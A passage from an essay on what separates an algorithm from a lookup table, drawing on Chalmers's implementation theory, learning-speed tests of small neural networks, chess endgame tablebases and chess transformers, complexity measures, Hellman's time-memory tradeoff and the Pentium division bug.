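Lists of inputs no longer help either. Suppose an object has three parts in conditions *a*, *b* and *c*, and each part adds the new input *I* to its own list, so the object moves to [*aI*, *bI*, *cI*]. What happens to the first part then depends only on *a* and *I*. In the carrying machine, the next digit of the answer has to depend on the carry as well, which is in a different part. The only way round this is for every part to copy every other part, which gives

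[*a*, *b*, *c*] → [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*].

That would work, but each part more than triples in length at every step. After 100 steps, it is at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. Models of a brain would need far more than three parts, and Chalmers calculates that a fake of this kind would be larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

The same kind of exponential growth rules out a complete table of conversation, but in both cases fakes remain logically possible, which Chalmers finds troubling. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, instead of a vast collection of separate ones, but admits that he doesn't know how to spell this out. His suggestion is close to the idea of reuse, which the jukebox lacks because it has a separate film for every sum. He also worries that the demand for separate regions is too strict, because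 ordinary computers move stored values around in memory as space becomes free.

The test checks whether a system carries out a particular procedure, which is narrower than checking whether it is a table. A table machine also has parts, such as the circuits that select a row, so it implements some combinatorial automaton. To show that it doesn't add by carrying, one must first describe carrying and say which parts to look for. This is easy for the adding machines, because somebody designed them, but harder for a trained network, because nobody designs its weights to correspond to steps.

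### Learning speed as a test

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) proposes a way to attribute algorithms to networks without finding such parts. Morrison thinks researchers have found them in only a handful of cases, perhaps because networks rarely have them. He also thinks inputs and outputs alone are not enough. He proposes that a network implements an algorithm because of how quickly it learns altered versions of its task.

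His example is a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add 2, computing 2*x* + 2. It might add 1 and then double, computing 2(*x* + 1). Or it might have memorised the four outputs. Training then continues with new answers, given by either 4*x* + 2 or 4*x* + 4. A network that uses 2*x* + 2 can get to 4*x* + 2 by changing only the multiplier, but to get to 4*x* + 4 it must change the added number too. A network that uses 2(*x* + 1) can get to 4*x* + 4 with one change, because that equals 4(*x* + 1), but it needs two changes to get to 4*x* + 2, which equals 4(*x* + ½). A network that has memorised its outputs must change all four in either case.

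| What the network has learned | Changes to reach 4*x* + 2 (6, 10, 14, 18) | Changes to reach 4*x* + 4 (8, 12, 16, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(*x* + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Four stored outputs | 4 | 4 |

(Morrison prints 18 as the last output for 4*x* + 4, but the formula gives 20.) If fewer changes mean faster learning, the three cases should produce three different patterns. But the prediction for the memorising network is unreliable, because it is based only on the number of changes, not their size. The four stored outputs have to rise by 20 in total to reach 4*x* + 2 and by 28 to reach 4*x* + 4. If small changes are quicker to learn, a network that had memorised everything could look as though it used 2*x* + 2.

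Morrison tried the idea on two small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had one input unit, three layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. He trained both on 2*x* + 2 until their errors were small, then trained them further on pairs of new mappings, such as 4*x* + 2 and 4*x* + 4, or 8*x* + 2 and 8*x* + 8. (He gives the third pair's multiplier as 12 in one place and 16 in another.) The first network learned 4*x* + 4 and its counterparts faster, while the second learned 4*x* + 2 and its counterparts faster. Morrison concludes that the first does not implement 2*x* + 2 but might implement 2(*x* + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(*x* + 1) but might implement 2*x* + 2.

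*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, by Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), reports a larger experiment, with 100 networks of the same shape instead of two. They trained each network on 2*x* + 2, with inputs from −50 to 50, and then on six pairs of new mappings. They attributed an algorithm to a network if it learned the predicted mapping faster in at least five of the six pairs. By this standard, 13 networks used 2*x* + 2, 54 used 2(*x* + 1), and 33 fitted neither. The wide range of inputs largely removes the problem about size, because positive and negative inputs balance out and a network starts almost equally far from both mappings in a pair.

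If each pair's result were a coin toss, about 22 of the 100 networks would have qualified by luck, so Morrison and colleagues can safely dismiss chance. But that calculation treats the six pairs as independent, although they are very similar. The calculation shows that most networks have a consistent preference, which might come from an algorithm or from another lasting feature, such as how easily a network's starting weights let it change the added number.

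Neither the networks' accuracy, even on inputs between 500 and 600, nor comparisons of their internal activity showed which group they belonged to, and their weights gave only a faint indication. The researchers could read off both *x* + 1 and 2*x* perfectly from every layer, but this was bound to happen because each is just a shifted or rescaled version of the input. They take these results as a sign that learning speed reveals differences that other methods miss, though the networks may differ in how they learn and not in how they calculate. A companion poster, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (2025), extends the method to networks that classify pictures of ellipses. Learning speed distinguished networks with separate detectors for area and circularity from networks with a joint detector for both, and the standard analyses of internal parts again did not.

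### The same sums under a different learning rule

Morrison points out that his definition makes a network's algorithm depend partly on its training data and its learning rule, the method that adjusts its weights after each error. He says these consequences are less objectionable than they first appear. But dependence on the learning rule is hard to accept if an algorithm is supposed to describe how a system gets from an input to an output.

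Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a number *w* and then adds a number *b*, with both set to 2. It doubles first and then adds 2, so it seems to be a clear case of 2*x* + 2. A learning rule that adjusts *w* and *b* separately can take it to 4*x* + 2 in one change. A different rule might scale both by the same factor, taking it to 4*x* + 4 in one change. Under the second rule, 2(*x* + 1) would fit Morrison's definition better, although the network still performs the same two operations in the same order on every input. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a network after its developers stop training it, or to a pocket calculator, which never had a learning rule.

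Morrison could reply that brains never stop learning, so their learning rule is part of the system that cognitive scientists want to explain. That is reasonable for brains, and knowing what a system will learn easily is useful in any case. But this is a better reason to treat learning speed as evidence about which algorithm a system has than to treat it as what makes it true that the system has that algorithm. Morrison and colleagues discuss this issue using a handcrafted network. Their method and a search for parts attribute different algorithms to the network, and they consider whether learning speed might itself be the ground truth.

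Learning speed could be evidence that distinguishes the carrying machine from the complete table of sums, whereas coverage cannot. Suppose an engineer converts both to a new arithmetic in which nobody carries from the units to the tens, so that 58 + 67 makes 115. The engineer would have to cut one wire in the carrying machine but rewrite 4,500 entries in the table.

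## Chess endgame tables and the trade of memory for time

An engineer who had kept the program that filled in the table of sums could change one line and run it again instead of rewriting 4,500 entries by hand. Chess players rely on endgame tables, which only a program could have filled. An endgame table lists every arrangement of a few chess pieces and gives the result of each if both sides play perfectly. It is clearly a lookup table, yet a short program can reproduce everything in it. This is awkward for the size criterion, which depends only on how short a description is.

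### Working backwards from checkmate

Suppose one side has a king and a queen and the other has only a king. Rotating and reflecting the board reduces the lone king's 64 possible squares to ten distinct ones. For each of these, the other king has at most 60 possible squares and the queen has 62, so there are up to 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. A program fills in the table as follows, counting each side's moves separately.

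1. It finds every position in which the side to move is already in checkmate and marks it "lost in 0".
2. It marks a position "won in 1" if some legal move leads to a position lost in 0.
3. It marks a position "lost in 2" if there are legal moves but all of them lead to positions already marked as won.
4. It repeats the last two steps with larger numbers until a round adds no new marks.
5. It marks everything left over as a draw.

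Larger tables depend on smaller ones. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the table for those pieces first. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, so the program also needs the tables for the resulting sets of pieces. *Op1*, an article from the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn (plus the kings), which requires 175 eight-piece tables. If the program considered only promotions to a queen, it would need just eight, but some entries would be wrong.

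Ronald de Man wrote the program that generates Syzygy, the standard set of endgame tables. The tables count moves to the next capture or pawn move, not to checkmate, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without either. Bojun Guo used the program to complete the seven-piece tables in 2018. According to revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, they cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In one of these positions, the losing side can delay the decisive capture for 1,034 moves, counting both sides. Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, gives a matching file size but uses the same count of positions for all tables of up to seven pieces, a small discrepancy because the smaller tables contain less than 1% of the total.

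### A short program for eighteen terabytes

De Man publishes the generator online as *syzygy1/tb*. A user types in the pieces, and the program writes one compressed file of outcomes and another of distances. Even if the program takes ten million bits, a generous estimate, the seven-piece files take about 1.5 × 10^14 bits, roughly fifteen million times as many. Their Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs them) is therefore tiny for their size. Column addition is only about a hundred times shorter than the list of two-digit sums, so the chess tables would pass the size criterion far more easily than addition does.

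But looking up a position doesn't involve running the generator. According to Lichess, its server finds an entry in its own eight-piece tables by converting the position into a number, using an index to find the right compressed block, and decompressing just enough of that block to get the value. Entries take a third of a bit on average, so they must share bits with their neighbours, but each position's number still identifies one place in the table, and the server reads the answer from there.

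The criterion therefore has to apply to the device that gives the answers, not to the answers themselves. Even then, it doesn't clearly separate algorithms from lookup tables. An uncompressed list would take 424 terabytes at one byte per position, and the Syzygy files are about 23 times shorter, but nobody would call them an algorithm for that reason.

The table and the generator differ more clearly on new inputs. The table has no entries for positions with eight pieces, or for seven-piece positions in which a player may still castle. The generator's method works for any number of pieces, although the program had to be changed even to handle seven. Haworth reports that it needed larger integers to number the positions, and that two endings had distances too long for the old format, which doubled the memory required. In the terms used for Levesque's books, the generator had the competence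 to handle seven pieces before it had the performance.

Complete eight-piece tables would need to cover about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, roughly ninety times as many as the seven-piece tables, and Lichess says it does not expect them soon. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Lichess announced tables for a subset, including a position that takes 584 moves to win. In this subset, a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. Neither can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece table, so Marc Bourzutschky could build the subset without most of the other eight-piece tables. The subset contains 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

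### Charging for time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which is exactly what the table saves. Aaronson notes that variants of the measure which count time and memory belong to complexity theory proper. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed one in the 1970s. If *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes, the Levin complexity of an object *x* is

Kt(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }.

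The logarithm makes sense when the program is unknown and has to be found by trying every candidate. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so it lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time would.

Because Levin's measure uses the logarithm of time, the time needed to generate the chess tables adds very little to their score. Guo used two machines with 560 processor threads between them, and revoof says the project took five months. If every thread performed three billion steps a second throughout, that makes about 2 × 10^19 steps, whose logarithm is 64. The generator then scores ten million for its length and 64 for its time. A program that contains the finished files and copies them out scores 1.5 × 10^14 for its length and about 47 for its time, so generating the tables adds only 17 bits more for time than copying them. The tables are still very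 simple by Levin's measure, but that doesn't help a player who needs an answer during a timed game.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that keeps time separate. The logical depth of an object is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, considering only programs nearly as short as the shortest:

depth_s(*x*) = min { *t*(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ K(*x*) + *s* },

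where *s* is the number of extra bits allowed. A long list of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program is hardly more than "print this list" and runs quickly. A long row of zeros is shallow too, since a short program prints it with little more work than writing it down. The endgame tables appear to be deep, because they have a short program but every known short program takes a very long time. Nobody has proved this, and a better program would lower the estimate. Haworth reports that changes to the code made generation nearly five times faster.

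Bennett compared deep objects to an ephemeris, a book that gives the positions of the planets for each day. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Endgame tables similarly contain no more information than the rules of chess, but save their users the calculation. Depth is a property of the files, so it is the same whether a server stores them or a machine is about to generate them, although the two cases differ in when the computation happens. Šekrst and Skansi say that a program consisting of a huge lookup table feels like cheating because it has packed the actual computation into its code.

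### Between searching and storing

The ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an eight-piece ending in which only one move, bishop to h1, would have saved the draw. Chess players took about thirty years to establish this conclusively. The first computer tool to resolve the position was FinalGen, which works each position out from scratch. The new Lichess tables give the same answer by lookup. FinalGen uses computing time in place of the tables' memory, and many other methods are possible that use some of each.

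The cryptographer Martin Hellman described a precise version of this trade of memory for time in 1980. His method applies to functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a familiar example being multiplication. Aaronson notes that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps by the school method, while the fastest known way to factor an *n*-digit number takes roughly 2^(*n*^(1/3)) steps.

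Suppose *f* encrypts a known message with a secret key, and there are *N* = 10^12 possible keys. An attacker sees the encrypted message *y* and wants the key. They could try all 10^12 keys and store nothing, or prepare a table of all 10^12 results and look up *y*.

Hellman's attacker instead builds chains in advance. They start with a random key, apply *f*, treat the result as the next key, and repeat this 10,000 times. They store only the first and last keys of each chain. Later, to recover the key behind *y*, they apply *f* to *y* repeatedly until the result matches the stored last key of a chain. They then recompute that chain from its first key, and the key just before *y* is usually the one they want.

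Chains that reach the same key merge and duplicate each other from then on, so one enormous set of chains would be wasteful. Hellman uses many smaller sets, each with a slightly altered version of *f*. With *t* sets of *m* chains, each *t* steps long, the attacker stores *M* = *mt* pairs and needs about *T* = *t*² steps. The sets should be as large as they can be without too much merging, which means *mt*² = *N*. It follows that

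*TM*² = *m*²*t*⁴ = *N*².

With *m* and *t* both 10,000, the attacker stores 10^8 pairs and takes 10^8 steps, instead of storing 10^12 pairs or taking 10^12 steps. Because the chains overlap, this recovers only about half of the keys, and the attacker needs more sets to cover the rest. Building the chains takes about 10^12 steps, so the method is worthwhile only if the attacker has many keys to find.

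No point on this curve marks where storing becomes computing. A stored pair can help recover up to 10,000 keys and isn't specific to any one of them, much like the entry for 8 + 7 in the carrying machine. But a method's position on the curve affects what happens when someone erases an entry or changes the cipher. Erasing one entry from the full table loses one answer, while erasing one of Hellman's pairs can lose thousands. Exhaustive search stores no entries to erase. If the cipher changes, exhaustive search needs only the new *f*, but an attacker using the table or the chains must rebuild them.

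### Functions with nothing better than a table

The sceptical argument was that an algorithm is just a well-compressed table. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most tables cannot be compressed much. He counted networks of relay contacts, a kind of electrical switch. Textbooks now usually apply his argument to circuits built from gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one.

Take functions that turn 20 bits into a single 0 or 1. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Now count the circuits. There are 16 kinds of gate, and each of a gate's two inputs can come from any of the *n* input bits or *s* gates, so the number of circuits with *s* gates is at most

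(16(*n* + *s*)²)^*s*.

For 30,000 gates this is less than 2^1,013,000, so fewer than one function in 2^35,000 has a circuit that small. A more careful count shows that most functions on *n* bits need roughly 2^*n*/*n* gates, about 52,000 here. Describing each gate takes some 35 bits, so the circuit's description is longer than the table, even though the circuit has far fewer gates than the table's million rows.

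Addition is a rare exception. The final carry when adding two ten-bit numbers is also a function of 20 bits, but column addition computes it with fewer than fifty gates. Whether a short procedure exists therefore depends on the function. This weakens the sceptic's position, because even if "algorithm" only meant "well-compressed table", hardly any table could be compressed enough to count as one.

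However, Shannon's argument doesn't identify which functions are difficult. For functions that people can define by a simple rule, the best proofs show only that a circuit needs a few times *n* gates. So nobody can rule out a device far smaller than 18.4 terabytes that quickly gives the result of every seven-piece ending.

### One circuit for each length

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so computing a function for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. The basic definition doesn't require the circuits in a family to have anything in common, so a family can compute something that no algorithm can. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But if the programs are numbered, the circuit for length *n* can ignore its input and output a single stored bit, which is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if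 it doesn't.

Complexity theorists call stored information of this kind advice, because it can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Any family of reasonably small circuits is equivalent to an efficient algorithm with reasonably short advice for each input length. The circuits contain both stored answers and computation, and the definition does not separate the two.

The usual remedy is to require uniformity, which means that one program must be able to print the circuit for every input length. Circuits for addition meet this requirement because each longer circuit only repeats the same column once more. This helps with Choi's odd verdict that such a circuit computes addition without knowing it, because the program that prints the circuit stays the same size as the numbers and the circuit get longer.

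Requiring that one short program can print every device doesn't exclude tables, though, because De Man's method prints an endgame table for any number of pieces, and a few lines of code would print a table of sums for numbers of any length. We also have to consider how quickly the printed devices grow. An extra binary digit in each number adds about five gates to the adder but quadruples the number of entries in the table of sums.

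### Playing chess without search

Another way to look for a smaller chess device is to train one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations before it rates a move. They took positions from ten million Lichess games, gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for every legal move, and recorded its estimate of the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The largest network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and has 270 million weights. It estimates the chance of winning for a given position and move in a single pass. The program chooses a move by comparing the estimates for all the legal ones.

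In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2713. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8%.

Its play involved some search. The network rates a checkmate in three moves and one in five as equally certain wins, so it could keep switching between plans and never finish the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest. A table that stores only wins, draws and losses has the same weakness, so Syzygy has a separate set of files for distances.

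The network is not a table of positions. Only 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set had appeared in training, mostly from the first few moves of games, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had. The network is also too small to hold a plain list of the training estimates. At 32 bits per weight, it takes about 8.6 billion bits. Each estimate falls into one of 128 bands and so needs seven bits, and the full list would take about 107 billion bits.

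But the network could still be a heuristic ensemble, meaning many partial rules, each valid on some inputs, that together determine the output. One such rule might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. Ruoss and colleagues describe their result as approximating a search algorithm. They found that networks with eight or more layers solved far more puzzles than networks with two or four layers and the same number of weights. Extra layers could help because they carry out successive steps of a search, or because they build complicated patterns out of simple ones. The ordinary test games came from the same site as the training games, one month later, so they barely test extrapolation.

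"Compressed table" is therefore a poor name for the network, since no part of it corresponds to a particular position. The network is a fixed procedure, but it is not a general algorithm for perfect chess, because it makes mistakes and is much weaker than the engine it imitates.

Later networks play strongly without searching during the game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, presents networks that, according to Ruoss and colleagues, outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using one pass through the network per move. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains a network on the judgements of Stockfish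 17 and claims that tests on unfamiliar positions show it can recombine what it has learned.

### Looking ahead inside a network

A network that doesn't search through moves might still consider future moves within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with search. They studied the network without the search. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, which Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

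In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it has computed about h4. Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so the researchers could replace one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position. They did this in a middle layer for the square where White's second move would land. Across the puzzles, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

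They also blocked a single connection that carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict White's next move after the current one. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

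These interventions resemble changing the carried 1 in the carrying machine and watching the next column. They are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but a detector for one familiar pattern, a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate, would also depend on h4. Another experiment makes such a detector less likely to be the full explanation. Some parts of Leela follow the movements of particular pieces. Blocking information from the future square only in the parts for the piece that would land there had a large effect in 60% of the longer puzzles. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the algorithm, and they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play or looks ahead in ordinary positions.

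*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the first point with evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

But a network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the internal numbers at each of Leela's layers into the move it would have chosen at that stage. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests found similar signs of look-ahead in these puzzles and in the ones Leela solved. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, though 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the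 internal numbers away from this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

Anyone who classified Leela as a look-ahead algorithm would have expected it to solve these puzzles, especially since nearly half end in checkmate. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the failures, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose, so taking a little more time to compare the two would have corrected nearly all of these errors.

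## Column addition and the Pentium divider: algorithms that contain tables

Leela combines its look-ahead with other parts that can override it, and nobody has a full list of those parts. Column addition is much simpler, combining only a stored table of one-digit sums with a loop that uses it. The whole procedure is an algorithm for adding long numbers, but each step in the loop is a lookup.

### One wrong sum in a hundred

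The table of single-digit sums has 10 × 10 = 100 entries. None exceeds 18, so each fits in five bits and the table takes 500 bits. The rest of the algorithm is a loop that moves through the columns and handles carrying, and none of its instructions is specific to a particular pair of digits. The same hundred entries are enough to add any of the 10^40 pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits.

Suppose a child who adds in columns has memorised 8 + 7 as 16, although she has 7 + 8 right. Anyone who knows how she adds can list her mistakes without testing her. She will get 199 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 wrong, because those are the sums with an 8 above a 7. Her answer will be 1 too high if this happens in the units column, 10 too high if it happens in the tens, and 11 too high if it happens in both. With twenty-digit numbers, about 18% of her sums will be wrong. In a complete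 table of the 10,000 sums, one wrong entry makes only one sum wrong, and nobody can work out which from the other 9,999.

### How the Pentium divided

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, also used a loop and a table to divide, and some of the table's entries were wrong. In school long division, a student estimates how many times the divisor goes into what is left, writes down that digit, subtracts, and moves on to the next digit. The Pentium did this in base four, so each round produced two binary digits of the answer instead of one. It also allowed negative digits, so the next digit could correct one that was slightly too high, much as 29 is three tens minus one.

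Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out a single round. The chip works with both numbers scaled to lie between 1 and 2. If *d* is the divisor and *p*ₖ is the current remainder, the chip picks a digit *q*ₖ from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and computes

*p*ₖ₊₁ = 4(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ*d*).

The quotient is *q*₀ + *q*₁/4 + *q*₂/16 and so on. The remainder must stay between −(8/3)*d* and (8/3)*d*, because even if every remaining digit were 2, they could account for only 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 8/3 times the divisor. If each digit keeps the remainder within these limits, the quotient is correct. The loop could go on indefinitely, but it stops after 34 rounds because the chip's registers have a fixed width.

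The chip used a table to choose each quotient digit. For many remainders, two neighbouring digits are both acceptable, so a rough estimate is enough. The chip therefore used only seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor, giving the table 2^11 = 2,048 cells. Five cells near the table's upper edge contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

The best-known failure is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Coe works through it in base four in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*. In decimal, the scaled divisor is 1.4999995 and the rounds go as follows.

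| Round | Remainder | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000365 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.998538 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.994154 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.976618 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.906473 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.625895 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.503580 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.985678 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.942715 | 2 (faulty chip: 0) |

In the ninth round, the faulty chip subtracted nothing and multiplied 3.942715 by 4. The result, 15.770859, was too large for a register that holds numbers from −8 to just under 8, so the register dropped 16 and the chip carried on from −0.229141. It made no further mistakes, but it had lost 4 from the ninth remainder. Undoing the eight multiplications by 4 and the original scaling by 2^22 gives

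4 × 2^22 / 4^8 = 256.

The chip gave 1.333739069, but the correct quotient begins 1.333820449 (Nicely, 2011). The chip had in effect divided 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, made the fault public after his Pentium gave wrong results in a study of prime numbers.

### Predicting which divisions fail

Coe, a chip designer, predicted this failure before he had touched a Pentium. He started from 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong, which a programmer named Andreas Kaiser had found in about 25 billion random trials. Coe inferred from the pattern in their binary digits that the chip divided in base four, and he built a model of the method. He then went to a computer shop and tried 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 on a Pentium. When he multiplied the answer by 3,145,727, the product was off by 256. On a later visit he tried several other kinds of division that should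 fail according to his model, and they did, while some cases halfway between them came out right.

Edelman gives a new proof of Coe and Peter Tang's result about which divisors are at risk. The first four binary digits after the point must match one of five patterns, and the next six must all be ones. About half a percent of divisors (5/16 × 1/64 = 5/1,024) meet both conditions, and the fault cannot affect division by any of the others. Testing could not have established this, because there are too many pairs of numbers to try. The result also gave a firm basis to a software repair that Coe and others were already working on. The program checks the divisor before dividing and, if it is at risk, multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but gives a divisor that is not at risk.

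Estimates of how often the fault appears depend heavily on which numbers people divide. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculates one error in 9 billion random divisions at the usual double precision, and one in 40 billion at single precision. At the double-precision rate, a faulty chip has about a 90% chance of passing a test of a billion random divisions. Intel used the one-in-9-billion figure to estimate that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* IBM, which made a competing processor, used different assumptions and estimated one error every 24 days for somebody who calculates for fifteen minutes a day.

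Pratt got a much higher error rate by taking whole numbers below 100, subtracting a millionth from each, and dividing them by one another. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one part in a million. The rule about divisors explains why, since a number just below a whole number tends to have a long run of ones in binary. These inputs are artificial, but they show that the "one in 9 billion" rate depends on the inputs being random as well as on the chip.

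### A table made of logic

The 2,048 cells do not exist as separate places on the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's transistors under a microscope with the metal layers removed, reports that the circuit has 112 rows of logic, each of which responds to a pattern of input bits. One row covers 64 cells at once, and no particular transistors correspond to the five wrong cells. The digit table therefore describes what the circuit does for each combination of bits, but the circuit itself is physically closer to a list of rules.

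The study also found that 16 cells were missing, although the chip could never reach 11 of them. Intel said that a script had failed to copy some entries. The study argues that the missing cells fit a mathematical mistake in drawing the table's upper boundary, a possibility Pratt had raised in 1995. This explanation is more convincing, because a copying error would be unlikely to leave gaps along one line. In the repaired chip, Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, including those the chip never reaches. This removed the jagged boundary and reduced the number of rows in use from 112 to 74. Adding entries to the table therefore simplified its logic, although the circuit stayed the same size.

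The chip's wrong answers could not have revealed all of this. Coe had conjectured that the table grouped its sixteen columns into six groups. Pratt pointed out that the errors could not confirm or rule this out, and inspection under a microscope later showed that the conjecture was wrong. Coe's model produced the same digits without a table, by comparing the remainder with a set of thresholds.

### Was the faulty chip still dividing?

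If implementing division means giving the right quotient, suitably rounded, for every pair of numbers, the faulty chip didn't implement it. Chalmers requires every rule to hold for every combination of values, so by his standard the chip didn't implement the division method it was designed to use either. The errors can't be excused as performance errors, because neither noise nor lack of memory caused them. An affected pair of numbers gave the same wrong answer every time.

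The function the chip computed has no short description except as the result of this division method with five wrong cells. That description is useful because it predicts both the correct answers and the mistakes, so it would be misleading to say only that the chip computed some other function. The loop worked as intended even in the ninth round, when it subtracted zero times the divisor and multiplied by 4. The fault was in the choice of digit, so "a division algorithm with a faulty digit table" is more accurate than a plain yes or no.

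### Do people remember that 4 + 3 is 7?

A child who adds in columns also has to get the one-digit sums from somewhere. Psychologists have long held that children count at first and that adults mostly retrieve small sums from memory. *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (Chen and Campbell, 2017) reviews a competing proposal that adults still count, but so quickly and automatically that they believe they are remembering.

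Both methods give 7, so the evidence comes from reaction times. In 2013, Barrouillet and Thevenot reported on sums of numbers from 1 to 4. When the two numbers differed, adults took about 20 milliseconds longer for each increase of one in the total, as they would if counting. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet then tested 90 adults on every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Among 51 who nearly always said they remembered small sums, the increase was 46 milliseconds per unit for the same group of sums. For larger sums with totals from 7 to 10, they found no reliable increase. They suggested that fast counting works only up to four because people can't hold more than about four items in attention at once.

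Chen and Campbell object that 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long if people count up to the total, yet the 51 adults answered the first about 48 milliseconds faster. They also find no break at four. When sums involving 1 are left out, average times rise steadily by 45 milliseconds per unit from a total of 5 to a total of 8, a range that includes sums such as 2 + 6. Campbell's own memory-retrieval model closely predicts the times for the small sums. These results make simple counting look doubtful, but a rival theorist's review isn't neutral, and a steady rise in reaction time doesn't by itself rule out every fast procedure.

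Column addition doesn't specify how to add two digits, so it works whether people recall the sum or count to it. In the model Uittenhove and colleagues propose, even people who count are moving along a memorised list of numbers, so tables and procedures would alternate from one level to the next.

### Shea's distinction

In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a single computational step content-specific if it gives suitable results only because of the particular contents at its input and output. When a network goes from an image of a train to the label "train", the step is appropriate because of what the image and the label represent, and it is little help in labelling a cherry. A step is non-content-specific if the same operation works whatever the content. The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow"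 to "Abe flies" would be just as good for other animals and abilities.

In column addition, going from 8 and 7 to 15 is content-specific, while writing down the last digit and carrying the rest is not. In the Pentium, choosing a digit from the table is content-specific, while subtracting and multiplying by 4 is not. So far, this distinction might only be a new name for the difference between a table and an algorithm.

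Shea's definition depends on why a step gets the right result, so it can distinguish the carrying machine from one that uses a complete table of sums, even though both follow a uniform procedure. The table machine always finds the matching row and prints what is there, so by uniformity alone it could be considered as general as the carrying machine. But its answer for 58 and 67 is correct only because that row contains 125.

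Shea's definition does not remove the dependence on level, as he acknowledges. He applies the term "content-specific" to a basic neural network's patterns of activity across whole layers, which he takes to be the level at which the network performs its task. Below that level, every unit multiplies, adds and passes on a value in the same way, and the computer running the network uses general operations throughout. The definition also fits intermediate cases poorly. A row of Pentium logic that covers 64 cells isn't specific to one input, but it doesn't apply the general rule for choosing digits either. Shea notes that a network as a whole doesn't work like a lookup table, because later layers can use the result of an early step many times.

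### Fixing the task and the level

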